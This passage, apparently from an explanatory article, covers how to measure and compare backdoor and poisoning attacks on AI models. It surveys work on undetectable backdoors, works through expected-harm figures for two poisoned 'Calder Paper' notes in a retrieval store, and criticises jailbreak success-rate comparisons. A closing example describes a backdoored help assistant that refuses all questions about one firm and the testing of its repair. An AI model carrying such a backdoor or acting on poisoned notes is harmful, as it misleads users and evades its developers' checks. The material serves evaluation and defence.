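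Later work extends the theory but has its own conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) scrambles the model with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, which hides backdoors from anyone inspecting the weights. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe that technique as far from practical and note that even honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits. Their own construction works for some deep networks and hides the backdoor even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. It requires a fixed random first layer and tight limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, so the attacker can't freely choose the payload.

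The scanners can still be useful against an attacker who can only add text to a training set, because that attacker can't install a signature check. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient test of a classifier's outputs can be guaranteed to find every backdoor.

### Comparing attacks

The attack success rate (ASR) ranks the narrow and broad Calder Paper notes as equals. To compare the damage they do, an operator can estimate the expected harm per million queries:

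harm = 1,000,000 × [π × ASR × h₁ + (1 − π) × f × h₂],

where π is again the share of queries with the trigger, f the false activation rate, and h₁ and h₂ the costs of an intended and an unintended activation.

| | Narrow note | Broad note |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99.99% | 98% |
| Intended activations per million queries | 475 | 475 |
| Unintended activations per million queries | 100 | 19,990 |
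| Harm if every activation costs 1 | 575 | 20,465 |
| Harm if an intended activation costs 100 and an unintended one costs 1 | 47,600 | 67,490 |

The broad note does 36 times as much harm as the narrow one if every false number is equally harmful, but only 1.4 times as much if the harm comes mainly from misleading people who were trying to reach Calder Paper. Someone who asked about parking will probably ignore a supplier's phone number. The formula also applies only if each note stays in the store for a million queries. With 20 misfires in every thousand queries, the broad note would probably be removed well before then, so the narrow one might do more damage overall.

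Expected harm is therefore useful to an operator who knows the system's traffic and can estimate how much harm mistakes do. A researcher usually knows neither and would have to assume both, and a single total would hide those assumptions. Reporting both ASR and specificity requires fewer assumptions, but two papers' figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. It likens many published comparisons of ASR to judging one medical treatment by survival after three years and another by survival after two.

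Attacks are often compared using different numbers of attempts per input. Many jailbreak studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 independent attempts. The number of attempts can also differ within one backdoor test. For example, a backdoor might ignore its trigger and produce the payload 1% of the time on every input. If the tester gave each triggered question 90 attempts and each untriggered question one, this backdoor would have an ASR of about 60% and a specificity of 99%.

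For poisoned text, separate rates for retrieval and compliance help predict how an attack would behave with a different retriever or model. A weight backdoor has no retrieval step, so comparing it with a poisoned document has to be done using the overall rates.

The most useful way to compare published attacks is probably by attack success rate and the false activation rate for each type of negative, with the number of questions and attempts behind each figure. Papers on poisoned text should also report the rates for each stage. Operators can then use data on their own traffic to calculate expected harm.

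### When a defence lowers the attack success rate

ASR can also mislead when researchers use it to judge a repair. Suppose a weight backdoor makes the help assistant answer every question about Calder Paper with "I am sorry, I cannot help with that." A developer edits the weights to remove it, then asks 100 questions about the firm. Five get that exact sentence, 60 get a refusal in other words, such as "We are sorry, we can't help", and 35 get a proper answer. If the developer counts only the exact sentence, ASR has fallen to 5% and the repair looks like a success, even though the assistant still refuses 65 of the 100 questions.

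A better test compares the repaired model with normal behaviour. If a clean copy of the model answers 70 of the same 100 questions properly, the share of normal performance still missing is

1 − (proper answers after the repair ÷ proper answers from the clean model) = 1 − 35 ÷ 70 = 50%.

The choice of measure can affect which repair a developer chooses. If they try several edits and keep the one with the lowest ASR, they may choose one that only rewords the refusal over one that restores more proper answers.

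The repair may also damage answers to questions without the trigger. If the edited assistant starts to refuse questions about meeting rooms, the repair has caused the kind of false activation that the original backdoor avoided. A low ASR doesn't rule out this damage, because an assistant that refused every question in new words would have an ASR of zero. The tester therefore needs to rerun the untriggered questions after the repair and compare the answers with the clean model's.
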